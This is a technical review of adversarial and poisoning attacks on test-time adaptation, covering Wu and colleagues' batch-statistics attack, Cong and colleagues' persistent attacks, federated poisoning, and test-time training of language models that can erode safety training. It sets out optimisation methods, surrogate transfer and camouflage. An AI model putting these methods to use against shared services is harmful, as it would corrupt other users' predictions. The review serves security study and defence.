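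When an operator runs several copies of a model, the Triton inference server distributes batches across all of them. Unless the operator synchronises the copies, each copy of an adapting model would learn only from its own share of the traffic. An attacker's lasting influence would then reach only the customers whose requests went to the same copy as the attacker's, and two customers could get different answers for the same picture.

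Giving each customer a separate model state doesn't protect a firm's users from one another if they share its account. In Nguyen and Nguyen's scenario, the attacker, victim and bystanders may share an account or device.

### What isolation costs

Methods like Tent need little memory to keep a separate state for each customer. *Towards Robust and Efficient Cloud-Edge Elastic Model Adaptation via Selective Entropy Distillation* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a cloud server adapts a model and sends only the normalisation parameters back to customers' devices. For ResNet-18, a common small image classifier with about 11.7 million parameters, this reduces the number of parameters to send by 99.91%, to roughly 10,000, or 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. A million customers' states would take up about 40 gigabytes. CoTTA changes every parameter in two copies of the network,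 so a separate state would need about 94 megabytes per customer, or 94 terabytes for a million customers.

A server could also keep a separate state for each customer while processing their inputs together. Under Tent the convolution weights are the same for every customer, so the server could pass a mixed batch through them and, at each normalisation layer, apply each customer's own statistics, scales and shifts to that customer's pictures. Model servers already do something comparable for models with a memory. OpenVINO's *Serving Stateful Models* describes a server that handles several independent sequences of requests with one model and matches each request to its sequence's memory state. The server can also check for idle sequences, every five minutes by default, and discard those that have been idle since the last check. Under a similar rule for TTA, a customer who paused for too long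 would start again from the source model. Triton likewise keeps a separate state for each place in a batch, as NVIDIA's *Implicit State Management* explains, but it still puts different sequences into the same batch. With TTA, separate states would not fully isolate customers if a layer still computed one mean and variance for the whole batch.

The cost in speed depends on how the operator isolates customers. Processing every request alone gives up the gains from dynamic batching, which in NVIDIA's test were more than threefold under heavy load and close to nothing under light load. Any extra delay comes on top of the time that adaptation already takes. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, compared nine TTA methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 sets of time constraints. The method that won most often with unlimited time lost 211 of these 240 evaluations. In one scenario,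 batches keep arriving at fixed intervals and the system loses any that it is too busy to process. If a method serves a share $\alpha$ of the batches and the frozen model, which keeps up, has accuracy $a_0$, adaptation pays only when

$$a_{\text{served}} > \frac{a_0}{\alpha}$$

In the survey by Maharana and colleagues, Tent raises accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.0% to 37.5%, so by this rule it could miss half the batches and still score slightly higher than the unadapted model. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent raises accuracy from 56.5% to 79.3%, so it must serve at least 71% of batches to match the unadapted model. Sreeram and colleagues did not compare shared and isolated states, but the condition applies to any isolation scheme that slows the service.

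The evidence on the loss of accuracy is mixed. Cong and colleagues found that most of TTT's gain on foggy pictures came from having already adapted to other foggy pictures. *TeamTTA* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that devices adapting alone generalise more slowly. In *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), however, sharing brought almost no benefit when there was no attacker. Ten participants who adapted alone with Tent averaged 81.08% on CIFAR-10-C and 68.59% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 81.19% and 68.13% when they pooled their updates.

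The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Each participant in that experiment had 150 batches of 100 pictures, which is plenty for Tent to learn from. Isolation should do little harm to a customer who sends thousands of similar pictures, but much more to one who sends a dozen. A small customer would also take longer to fill a useful batch. At ten pictures a second, one customer needs 20 seconds to fill a batch of 200, while a shared service receiving 3,000 pictures a second needs 67 milliseconds. An operator would therefore most want to pool small customers.

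A customer can also run the model on their own device, which avoids the shared server. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for phones and other small devices, reports that the SHOT method improved accuracy by a factor of 2.25 after adapting on 512 samples and used 8% more peak memory than the unadapted model on a Raspberry Pi. It recommends adapting periodically instead of at every inference. *LeanTTA* (2025) proposes a stateless, gradient-free method for such devices.

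### Actual use and assumed use

No public service appears to be documented as adapting one model across its customers' inputs. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company could do so without announcing it, and a change that takes one line of code would be hard to detect from outside. Still, the shared service described in the attack papers remains a hypothesis about how models are deployed.

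The examples from vehicles and medicine also serve mostly as motivation. Lu and colleagues describe a car that enters a dimly lit tunnel and meets objects it does not recognise. Sreeram and colleagues mention tumour segmentation, wildlife cameras and drones that inspect crops. These are plausible uses of TTA rather than reported ones, and the papers' experiments use standard image collections. BoTTA comes closer to practice because it measures adaptation on real hardware, though still in a test.

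The most detailed plans for sharing are cloud-to-device systems. In Lu and colleagues' TeamTTA, cameras, drones or phones classify pictures with their own copy of a model and upload the ones it classifies confidently. The cloud stores these in a buffer, where CLIP, a large model trained on matched images and text, filters out pictures that belong to none of the known classes. CLIP then acts as a teacher for a cloud copy of the small model, and the cloud sends the updated parameters to all the devices. When the network is poor, it instead sends a running mean and variance computed from all the devices' uploads. One device's pictures can therefore change the model on all the others, even though each device makes its own predictions.

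Chen and colleagues use a similar loop, with a surveillance camera in an industrial park as their example. Their devices leave out pictures on which the model is very confident or very unsure. An earlier design, *Cloud-Device Collaborative Adaptation to Continual Changing Environments in the Real-world* (2022), instead uses the uncertain pictures to update a teacher model and a student model in the cloud. These rules select pictures that are useful for learning, and a malicious sender's pictures can meet them too. Both TeamTTA and Chen and colleagues' system also keep uploads in a buffer, so one upload can contribute to several updates. An operator who discovered an attack and restored the source parameters would also have to clear the buffer, or the malicious pictures in it would affect the model again.

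TeamTTA describes devices that adapt alone as "knowledge silos" and proposes pooling their inputs to overcome this isolation. If systems like this reach the market, it will become easier for an attacker to share an input stream with a victim, although the attacker would have to control one of the participating devices.

### FedPoisonTTP

Federated learning is another way to share what a model learns. Each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends only parameter updates to a central server, which averages them. In federated test-time adaptation, the server sends out a global model with parameters $\theta^t$, and each client adapts it to its own unlabeled stream and returns the change $\Delta\theta_i^t$. The server then computes

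$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i^t$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of data that client $i$ adapted on and $\eta$ scales the combined update. Clients never share a batch, so an attacker can reach the others only through the averaged update.

Iftee and colleagues tested how much damage this permits. Their attacker sees the global model in each round it joins, but not the other clients' pictures or individual updates. It subtracts its own estimated contribution from the global model's recent changes and uses the remainder to predict the next global model. It then alters its own pictures so that the model becomes uncertain about them and gives almost no probability to the correct class. The attack's objective also keeps the pictures' internal feature statistics close to those of unaltered pictures, which is meant to make the damage carry over to other clients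 and the pictures harder to detect.

In the main experiment, five of ten clients were malicious and each poisoned half of every batch of 100, so a quarter of all inputs were malicious. All pictures had the highest level of corruption. The table gives the five honest clients' accuracy, in per cent, during the attack. "Averaged" means FedAvg, the standard averaging rule.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
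|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.66 | 53.24 |
| Tent, each client alone | 80.97 | 67.18 |
| Tent, updates averaged | 77.95 | 55.15 |
| CoTTA, each client alone | 78.45 | 61.73 |
| CoTTA, updates averaged | 74.82 | 50.67 |

With Tent, sharing updates with the attackers lowered the honest clients' accuracy by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 12 on CIFAR-100-C. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was still far higher than with a frozen model, but on CIFAR-100-C the attack removed nearly all of the benefit of adaptation, and with CoTTA their accuracy was lower than with the frozen model. Three other ways of combining updates, two of them designed to personalise the result for each client, changed these figures by less than half a percentage point.

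Iftee and colleagues measure the damage against runs in which all ten clients are honest, which gives larger losses for CoTTA (15 points on CIFAR-100-C). That comparison is doubtful because CoTTA's accuracy for honest clients also fell when every client adapted alone, from 81.78% to 78.45% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.24% to 61.73% on CIFAR-100-C, even though an attacker cannot influence clients who share nothing. The paper does not explain the drop. Part of it may arise because the first figure averages over ten clients and the second over five, but the same change lowers the frozen model's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by only one point. Comparing clients who adapt alone with clients who share, both during the attack, avoids this problem and gives a loss of about 11 points.

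The same paper also reports results for two earlier attacks in the federated setting. Wu and colleagues designed their Distribution Invading Attack for victims in the same batch, and it left honest Tent clients at 81.03% and 65.91%, close to what they scored alone. Cong and colleagues' attack, which aims at lasting updates, lowered them to 78.99% and 56.86%. Separate batches therefore seem to give clients real protection against attacks through batch statistics but little against attacks that persist in the parameters.

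It is unclear how far the result extends to weaker attackers. The threat model describes a single malicious client, but the main results use five out of ten, and few real federations would have attackers on half their devices. Accuracy also fell with smaller batches. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 63.47% with batches of 200 and 47.01% with batches of 10, averaged over honest clients and the unaltered pictures of malicious ones. But small batches make Tent less accurate even without an attacker, and they also increased the rounds of averaging from 75 to 1,500, so the poisoning cannot explain the whole difference.

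### Language models that train on prompts

Language models can also adapt to unlabelled inputs. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers the same prompt many times and the most common answer serves as the pseudo-label. Training rewards answers that match the pseudo-label, making them more likely. Suppose six of ten sampled answers to an arithmetic problem are 42. If each of these earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.6. Relative to that average, the majority answers score +0.4 and the rest −0.6, so the update favours 42 whether or not it is correct. Like entropy minimisation, the method relies on the model being right more often than not.

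Language models generally normalise each token's features separately, so prompts in a batch do not influence one another through batch statistics. The only concern is parameter updates, and whether they affect other users depends on what happens to the new weights. In standard test-time training, as *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes, the model takes a few gradient steps, answers the prompt and then returns to its original weights, so one user's prompt does not affect anyone else's answer. The updates would be shared if a provider trained one copy of the model on many users' prompts and kept the result, for example to keep improving at a type of question customers often ask. Someone who submitted many prompts on which the majority answer was wrong could then make that error more likely for everyone. A provider could avoid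 this by keeping a separate set of small added weights for each customer. This protects other customers, but Antonelli and colleagues found that a requester's own adaptation can still weaken the model's safety training.

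## Attacks that act within a single batch

An attacker who shares only one batch with a victim can change the victim's prediction. Wu and colleagues showed this with the Distribution Invading Attack, in which a few added pictures make the model misclassify the victim's unaltered picture. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that they knew of no previous work on how an attacker could exploit test-time adaptation. *MedBN* later used the attack to test a defence.

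In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's current parameters and can see every other image in the batch, but cannot alter those images, the training data or the model.

### The two-level problem

The attacker has to predict how each image will change the model during adaptation, and choose images that will mislead the adapted model.

Let $M$ be the malicious pictures and $B$ the benign ones. Write $s(M)$ for the means and variances that the normalisation layers compute from the combined batch, and $\varphi$ for the scales and shifts. The attacker's problem is then

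$$\min_{M}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\varphi^*(M),\,s(M)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \varphi^*(M)=\arg\min_{\varphi}\; L_{\text{TTA}}\big(M\cup B;\,\varphi,\,s(M)\big)$$

In the inner minimisation, the TTA method adapts the model by lowering its own loss, such as entropy. In the outer one, the attacker searches for images that make the adapted model give the wrong answer. Most TTA methods take only one gradient step per batch, so in practice $\varphi^*$ is $\varphi-\eta\,\partial L_{\text{TTA}}/\partial\varphi$.

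The attacker solves this by simulating the adaptation privately 500 times. In each round, the attacker combines the current malicious pictures with the benign ones, recomputes the statistics, takes the TTA step and measures the attack loss. The attacker then calculates how the loss depends on each pixel of the malicious pictures, moves every pixel value by 1/255 of the full range in the direction that reduces the loss, and resets any invalid value to the nearest valid one. Since 500 steps add up to almost twice the full range, a pixel can reach any colour from any starting point. Attackers also use this procedure, called projected gradient descent, for evasion. Wu and colleagues got nearly identical success rates with a different optimiser.

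### Leaving out the parameter update

The inner step makes the calculation expensive. The attacker has to work out how a pixel affects the TTA gradient, and then how the resulting change in the scales and shifts affects the victim's prediction. In most experiments, Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating the scales and shifts as fixed, so that $\varphi^*(M)\approx\varphi$. This leaves

$$\min_{M}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\varphi,\,s(M)\big)$$

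which has only one level, because the statistics come from an ordinary pass through the network and require no minimisation.

The approximation works because one TTA step is small. With the optimiser and learning rate in these experiments, a step moves each scale or shift by roughly 0.001, while the statistics are recomputed for every batch. Including the step changed the success rate by less than one percentage point in most comparisons and by about 2.5 points at most, and sometimes lowered it. It also made the computation take about ten times as long.

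The simpler problem no longer contains $L_{\text{TTA}}$, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the operator uses Tent, pseudo-labelling or recomputed statistics alone, as long as the model recomputes its statistics from the batch.

The shortcut is less effective when adaptation changes the parameters more. With five malicious images per batch on ImageNet-C, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the attack's success rate against Tent from 75.73% to 52.00%. Taking five adaptation steps instead of one lowered it to 58.13%. With 20 malicious images per batch, the attack still succeeded every time under either change. The higher learning rate also reduced accuracy on benign images by about four points.

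For a single channel, a short derivation shows which way to push a malicious value. Let $\hat z=(z-\mu)/\sigma$ be a value after normalisation, with scale 1 and shift 0. The victim's output responds to malicious value $z_j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_v}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{1}{n\sigma}\,\big(1+\hat z_v\,\hat z_j\big)$$

The 1 in the bracket is the effect through the mean, and the product is the effect through the variance. (The formula in the paper's appendix has a minus sign inside the bracket, apparently by mistake.) Suppose a batch of 200 has $\sigma=1$ and the victim's normalised value is 1. Raising a malicious value of 3 lowers the victim's output by 4/200, or 0.02, per unit. Raising a malicious value of −3 instead increases the victim's output by 0.01 per unit, because the malicious value moves closer to the mean and so reduces the variance.

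The best direction therefore depends on the victim's value and, through $\mu$ and $\sigma$, on the other values in the batch, which is why reading the rest of the batch is so useful to the attacker. Because of the factor $1/n$, the share of malicious pictures should matter more than their number.

### Three goals

The attack loss depends on what the attacker wants. Let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the adapted model gives a label high probability. To give one victim picture $x_v$ a chosen wrong label $y'$, the attacker minimises

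$$L_{\text{attack}}=\ell(x_v,\,y')$$

For general degradation, the attacker tries to make the model wrong about all the benign pictures, whatever wrong labels they receive. With $y_B$ for their correct labels, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\,\ell(B,\,y_B)$$

A targeted attack may also disturb other predictions in the batch, which could alert an operator who monitors them. To avoid this, the attacker can add a term that keeps the other benign pictures, $B'$, correctly classified:

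$$L_{\text{attack}}=\ell(x_v,\,y')+\omega\,\ell(B',\,y_{B'})$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about sparing them.

Both losses that cover other people's pictures use the correct labels, which the operator does not have. An attacker who can see the pictures could label them by hand or use the predictions the model makes without the attack. Wu and colleagues used the true labels, so their results for these goals may be somewhat better than a real attacker would get.

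### Success against a chosen victim

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, all at corruption severity 3 out of 5. The source model was a 26-layer residual network for the CIFAR sets and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C. They ran six TTA methods on batches of 200 images: recomputed statistics, Tent, and self-training with hard, soft, robust and conjugate pseudo-labels. Conjugate pseudo-labels are derived from the loss used to train the source model. Each batch counted as one attempt, with a randomly chosen victim and wrong label, for a total of 750 attempts on each CIFAR set and 375 on ImageNet-C.

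The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| | Malicious inputs | Recomputed statistics | Tent | Lowest of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.87 | 23.20 | 23.20 |
| | 20 | 55.47 | 45.73 | 45.73 |
| | 40 | 92.80 | 83.87 | 82.93 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.80 | 26.40 | 26.13 |
| | 20 | 93.73 | 72.80 | 71.60 |
| | 40 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.80 | 75.73 | 57.87 |
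| | 10 | 99.47 | 98.67 | 92.80 |
| | 20 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Even the lowest attack success rates are far above chance. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10-C model with recomputed statistics misclassifies 10.73% of pictures. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a victim picture would receive the attacker's chosen label about 1.2% of the time. Ten malicious pictures raise that to more than 20%.

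Recomputing statistics alone was the most vulnerable option, or tied for it, in every row. Wu and colleagues explain that the attack disturbs only the statistics, so a method that also updates parameters makes the model slightly different from the one the attacker planned for. The protection is small, and with ten malicious images on ImageNet-C it lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points.

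It is less clear why ImageNet-C is so much easier to attack than CIFAR-10-C. An ImageNet image has about 49 times as many pixel values for the attacker to adjust as a CIFAR-10 image, and the model that classifies it has 53 normalisation layers instead of 28. That model is also less accurate before any attack. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributes.

### General degradation and attacks that spare other inputs

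Under recomputed statistics, 20 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 raised the benign error rate on ImageNet-C from 47.79% to 79.03%. That is about 56 more mistakes among the 180 benign pictures, or nearly three per malicious picture. Under Tent, the rate rose from 45.45% to 75.01%. The CIFAR models were harder to disturb. Under recomputed statistics, 40 malicious pictures raised the error rate from 10.73% to 28.02% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.52% to 58.41% on CIFAR-100-C.

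On ImageNet-C, an attack can raise the error rate on benign pictures above that of the frozen model, which is about 60%. Under recomputed statistics, five malicious pictures per batch left the benign error rate at 57.42%, slightly below the frozen model's, but ten per batch, or one picture in 20, raised it to 67.18%. An operator who expected that many malicious pictures would do better to leave the model frozen.

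An attacker can target one picture while doing much less damage to the rest of the batch. Wu and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.1 and attacked CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious pictures under recomputed statistics. Accuracy on the other benign pictures fell by about two percentage points, and the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of attempts. The success rate dropped by roughly ten points for most models, but a wide residual network with 28 layers became much harder to attack.

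### Camouflaged inputs

The malicious images in these experiments only had to have valid pixel values. Wu and colleagues show one that started as random noise and still looks like noise, so a person checking uploads would notice it at once. They therefore tried two ways of making such images look ordinary.

One constraint limited how much each colour value in an existing picture could change. With a limit of 8 levels out of 255, the changes are almost invisible. The attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C, but it needed 32 malicious pictures, compared with 16 when any valid picture was allowed. With a looser limit of 32 levels, five malicious pictures did about as well as five unrestricted ones.

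The other method hides the changes in simulated weather. If the benign pictures show falling snow, the attacker covers clear pictures with tiny simulated flakes, choosing their intensity and direction to serve the attack. For fog, the attacker adjusts the inputs to an algorithm that generates random, cloud-like textures. With twenty such pictures per batch, the attack succeeded in 60 to 68% of attempts with snow and 72 to 84% with fog, depending on the TTA method. With twenty unrestricted pictures, it had succeeded every time.

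The weather results are imprecise because ImageNet-C provides only 25 batches for each corruption at this batch size. A rate of 64% means 16 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Tent's 68% is only one more success than the 64% for recomputed statistics. Wu and colleagues also judged the camouflage themselves, by eye, and report no test with human inspectors. Still, it would be unwise to rely on someone glancing through the uploads.

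### Architecture, corruption and batch size

Wu and colleagues first suspected that models with more normalisation layers would be easier to attack, since the disturbance can enter through each layer. Their results on CIFAR-10-C under recomputed statistics were less clear-cut. The last three columns show attack success rates in per cent for 10, 20 and 40 malicious inputs.

| | Normalisation layers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
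|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 16 | 41.73 | 60.13 | 79.07 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 25 | 16.27 | 46.00 | 93.73 |
| ResNet-26 | 28 | 25.87 | 55.47 | 92.80 |

VGG-19, an older design with the fewest such layers, was the easiest to attack with 10 or 20 malicious pictures and the hardest with 40. Wu and colleagues revised their hypothesis, proposing that extra layers increase the risk once there are enough malicious inputs. This fits the table, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, which also differ in many other ways.

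Training on heavily altered pictures, which makes a model more accurate under corruption, helped only a little. With 10 malicious pictures on ImageNet-C, two such methods lowered the attack's success rate from 99.47% to 98.40% (AugMix) and 96.00% (DeepAugment). Updating on fewer inputs did not reliably protect models either. ETA, a refinement of Tent, selects reliable inputs for its parameter updates but still computes its statistics from the whole batch. With 10 malicious pictures on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded less often against ETA than against Tent (81.60% versus 98.67%), but with 20 on CIFAR-10-C it succeeded more often (53.07% versus 45.73%).

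The type of corruption mattered more. Attacks using five malicious pictures succeeded 48% of the time on brightened ImageNet-C pictures, which the model classifies well, but 96% of the time on low-contrast pictures and 100% on pictures with defocus blur. Attacks also succeeded more often when the corruption was more severe, which Wu and colleagues attribute to less confident predictions. The attack is therefore strongest under severe shifts, where operators have the most reason to adapt.

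As the formula for a single channel suggests, the share of malicious pictures matters more than their number. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. Under recomputed statistics, success rates stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at nearly 100% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, however, they fell from 93.73% with batches of 200 to 75.25% with batches of ten. In a batch of ten, 10% is a single picture, so on a server that makes small batches, one upload can control the label on another user's picture if the attacker has the information these experiments assume.

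### Models without batch normalisation

Wu and colleagues tried a much simpler attack than the optimised one on TTT, using a residual network with group normalisation on CIFAR-10-C. The attacker turned some pictures upside down and submitted them among the 200 in each trial. Wu and colleagues did not run the optimised attack on a model without batch normalisation.

TTT's rotation task assumes that each image arrives the right way up. If an image arrives upside down, its rotation label is off by 180 degrees, and the gradient step trains the feature extractor on the wrong label. Ten rotated images raised the error rate on benign images from 14.48% to 18.84%, and 40 raised it from 14.50% to 25.39%.

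This attack is weaker because it can't make the model assign a chosen label to a chosen victim. But the attacker doesn't need to know the parameters or anyone else's pictures, and only has to guess that the operator uses TTT with rotations.

### What the attacker has to know

The attack almost certainly works through the batch statistics, since it succeeded under recomputed statistics, where nothing else can carry its influence. Wu and colleagues also compared the statistics in all 53 normalisation layers of the ImageNet model with and without the attack. The statistics differed little in most layers but shifted clearly in the last few, especially the 52nd.

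Whether an outsider could do the same depends on how easily they could get the information the attack uses. The parameters may be the easier part to get. Wu and colleagues downloaded their ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public collection. If an operator did the same and only recomputed the statistics, anyone could obtain the parameters in use. With Tent, the scales and shifts carried over from one attempt to the next in the experiments. The attacker always had the latest values, which an outsider would not have.

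The assumption that an attacker can read the other pictures in the batch is harder to meet. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a malicious insider, and in the earlier version of their paper they concede that the pictures might be difficult to get in practice, since some users keep their uploads secret. The attack would still help an insider who can read uploads and parameters but can't edit the results, because it would let them change someone's prediction. That threat is credible but much narrower than one from any customer of a shared service.

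The attacker also needs time, which the experiments do not limit. Anyone who designs pictures for a batch after reading it has to finish before the server processes it. Computing gradients roughly triples the computation in a pass through the network, so 500 rounds take about 1,500 times as much as the server's own pass over the same batch. A server answering live requests would have returned its predictions long before the attacker finished. An overnight job on stored pictures would leave enough time, if the attacker knew how the job would divide them into batches.

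The high success rates therefore apply to a well-informed attacker with time to prepare. In the published version, Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot see the other users' pictures. With five malicious inputs, this attacker did clearly worse. They expected attacks without access to the model's parameters to be harder and, apart from the rotated pictures, report none.

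## Attacks that persist through later model updates

An attacker who can make lasting changes to the model doesn't need to share a batch with the victim. Cong and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) tested this kind of attack on TTT, DUA, Tent and RPL. Their attacker tries to lower accuracy for everyone rather than make the model assign a chosen label to one image.

### What the attacker knows

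The attacker knows which test-time adaptation method the operator uses and where to submit pictures, and can collect data that resembles the training data. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, training settings or parameters, cannot see any of its outputs, and cannot control when the malicious pictures arrive.

Cong and colleagues' attack is grey-box, since the attacker is assumed to know the test-time adaptation (TTA) method but never has the deployed model's parameters. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) lists it as white-box. Cong and colleagues defend the assumption about the method by arguing that operators should publish their TTA methods for security review, as cryptographers do with ciphers. A company could decline, but the attacker could still guess the method, and the same malicious images work against both Tent and RPL.

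### How inputs transfer from a surrogate

An attacker without access to the target model trains a surrogate model and uses it to design the malicious images. Cong and colleagues trained their surrogates on 70,000 ImageNet images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained the target models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contained none of those images.

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and changes its pixels step by step to increase a chosen loss on the surrogate. No colour value may move by more than 32 levels out of 255. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels on the surrogate, and $g_t$ the same gradient on the target. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the target's loss by approximately

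$$\Delta L_t \approx \alpha \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$$

The step raises the target's loss if the two gradients mostly agree in sign, with each pixel value weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. Suppose the signs agreed at only 55% of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour picture, and the target's gradient were the same size at each. The step would still raise the loss a tenth as much as it would with full knowledge of the target. Some agreement is likely because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features.

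To avoid fitting the alterations too closely to the surrogate, the attacker randomly resizes the picture with 50% probability before computing each gradient, and accumulates gradients over successive steps. All of this happens offline, so the attacker sends the target no queries that a monitor could notice.

The experiments are a harder test of transfer for Tent and RPL than for TTT. The attacks on Tent and RPL used a VGG-11 surrogate against residual networks with 18 and 50 layers, which are a newer design. The attacks on TTT used residual networks as both surrogate and targets, and one of the four targets had the same architecture as the surrogate. For the CIFAR-100 targets, the surrogate data covered only part of what the target had learned. But all the data were small photographs of everyday objects, and no experiment tested whether an attacker could find a good enough substitute for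 more specialized data, such as a hospital's scans.

### Misleading the rotation task

To attack TTT, Cong and colleagues look for one alteration that makes the rotation task difficult at all four angles. They take 20 steps to increase the surrogate's rotation loss at each angle in turn, then repeat the whole cycle three times.

The rotation labels that TTT uses on these pictures are correct. The harm comes from fitting the feature extractor to misleading patterns in the pixels, which damages features that the classification branch also needs. On the target, malicious pictures had rotation losses of around 1.5, while benign pictures had losses close to zero. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct angle a probability of about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four angles. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct logit has magnitude $1-p$, so malicious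 pictures produce strong updates and benign ones produce almost none.

On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 malicious images lowered accuracy on images with severe glass blur, where an operator would want test-time training (TTT) to help, from 62.90% to 26.00%. Accuracy on uncorrupted images fell much less, from 93.50% to 86.60%. Cong and colleagues also found that reducing colour depth, resizing the images or compressing them did not prevent the damage.

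Cong and colleagues consider TTT the easiest of the four methods to attack. They attribute this to the fact that TTT updates the whole feature extractor instead of only the normalisation layers. This is plausible, but TTT also uses a different loss and updates after every image, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

### Noise that shifts DUA's running statistics

DUA has no loss for an attacker to increase, so the attack needs no surrogate model. Cong and colleagues added random noise to images, which distorts DUA's running statistics.

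Suppose a channel has a variance of 1 on benign pictures and 6 on noisy ones, with the same mean. With the settings in these experiments, the first ten pictures to reach a fresh model together supply about 55% of its running statistics. If all ten are noisy, the stored variance becomes

$$0.45\times 1+0.55\times 6=3.75$$

The standard deviation is then about 1.9, so the layer shrinks benign values to roughly half their usual size.

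Twenty noisy pictures lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on uncorrupted pictures from 93.00% to 77.50%, and 100 lowered it to 65.43%. Benign pictures can do similar harm. When Cong and colleagues adapted the same network to benign low-contrast pictures, its accuracy on uncorrupted pictures fell to 65.40%. Its accuracy on glass-blurred pictures fell from 58.10% to 39.30%, compared with 42.00% after 500 noisy pictures. They do not state how many low-contrast pictures they used, so the comparison is rough, but it weakens their conclusion that malicious inputs consistently do the most damage.

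### High-entropy inputs against Tent and RPL

Against Tent, the attacker alters pictures to make the surrogate's predictions as uncertain as possible, by taking 200 steps to increase their entropy:

$$\max_{\delta}\; H\big(f_s(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le \tfrac{32}{255}$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate. This needs no label. Cong and colleagues use the resulting pictures against RPL as well, because RPL's loss also increases when the probability of the leading class falls.

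These attacks required far more input. After 40 malicious batches of 200 pictures each (8,000 in total), the CIFAR-10 network lost 12.53 points on fog and 15.20 on low contrast under Tent, and 7.73 and 10.07 under RPL. The CIFAR-100 network lost about 20 points under Tent on both uncorrupted and glass-blurred pictures.

Even during this attack, an adapting model could be much more accurate than a frozen one. RPL's accuracy on low-contrast pictures fell from 81.30% to 68.73% on a 50-layer network, but the frozen network's accuracy was only 24.90%. Adaptation would still have been the better choice for an operator who expects severe contrast shift. On uncorrupted pictures, however, Tent's accuracy on the 18-layer network fell to 84.37%, below the frozen model's 93.00%.

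### Ten malicious inputs or a tenth of the stream

The paper's best-known result is that ten malicious inputs reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Cong and colleagues attribute this drop to TTT in their introduction, but their detailed results show that it occurred with DUA. The 76.20% figure is the accuracy of the frozen 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 that they later adapted with DUA. The TTT version of that network started at 65.20%.

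The introduction also reports that TTT's accuracy fell by only 6.13 points when a tenth of the stream was malicious. The mixed streams for TTT and DUA contained 100 pictures, so about ten were malicious, roughly the same number as in the other result. In that result, however, the ten malicious pictures reached a fresh model in a row with nothing to counteract them, whereas the mixed stream also included about 90 benign pictures. The mixed-stream experiments also used an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Since the method, network, dataset and order may all differ, comparing the two figures does not show how much benign traffic protects the model.

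In tests of DUA on a single network, the damage depended heavily on when the noisy pictures arrived. Twenty of them lowered a fresh model's accuracy on uncorrupted pictures by 15.5 percentage points. After 500 benign pictures, another twenty noisy ones lowered it only from 91.77% to 91.40%, because DUA's formula by then gives each new picture a weight of about 0.5%, so twenty make up less than a tenth of the running statistics. The 15.5-point drop therefore depends on the attacker reaching the model before ordinary users do, which Su and colleagues consider unrealistic.

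Earlier traffic protects test-time training (TTT) less. Adapting to 5,000 benign images raised its accuracy on glass blur from 62.90% to 71.40%, but 100 malicious images then reduced it to 48.80%.

Inserting about 1,600 malicious pictures over 40 batches, a fifth of the inputs, lowered Tent's accuracy by 2.90 points on uncorrupted pictures and 11.60 points on low-contrast ones. Reviewers of the paper noted that these experiments cover a short attack window, when the malicious share may be much higher than in the service's overall traffic.

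### Recovery

Cong and colleagues then followed each attack with benign images that had the same corruption as the evaluation images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks on glass blur. The last column gives accuracy after the same number of benign images with no prior attack.

| Method | Before | Malicious pictures | After attack | Benign pictures | After recovery | Never attacked |
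|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 62.90 | 100 | 26.00 | 500 | 57.40 | 66.10 |
| TTT | 62.90 | 100 | 26.00 | 5,000 | 71.50 | 71.40 |
| DUA | 58.10 | 100 | 46.33 | 100 | 58.63 | 66.97 |
| DUA | 58.10 | 100 | 46.33 | 500 | 66.67 | 66.97 |
| Tent | 63.90 | 8,000 | 57.40 | 8,000 | 60.90 | 68.93 |
| RPL | 63.90 | 8,000 | 59.57 | 8,000 | 62.67 | 65.63 |

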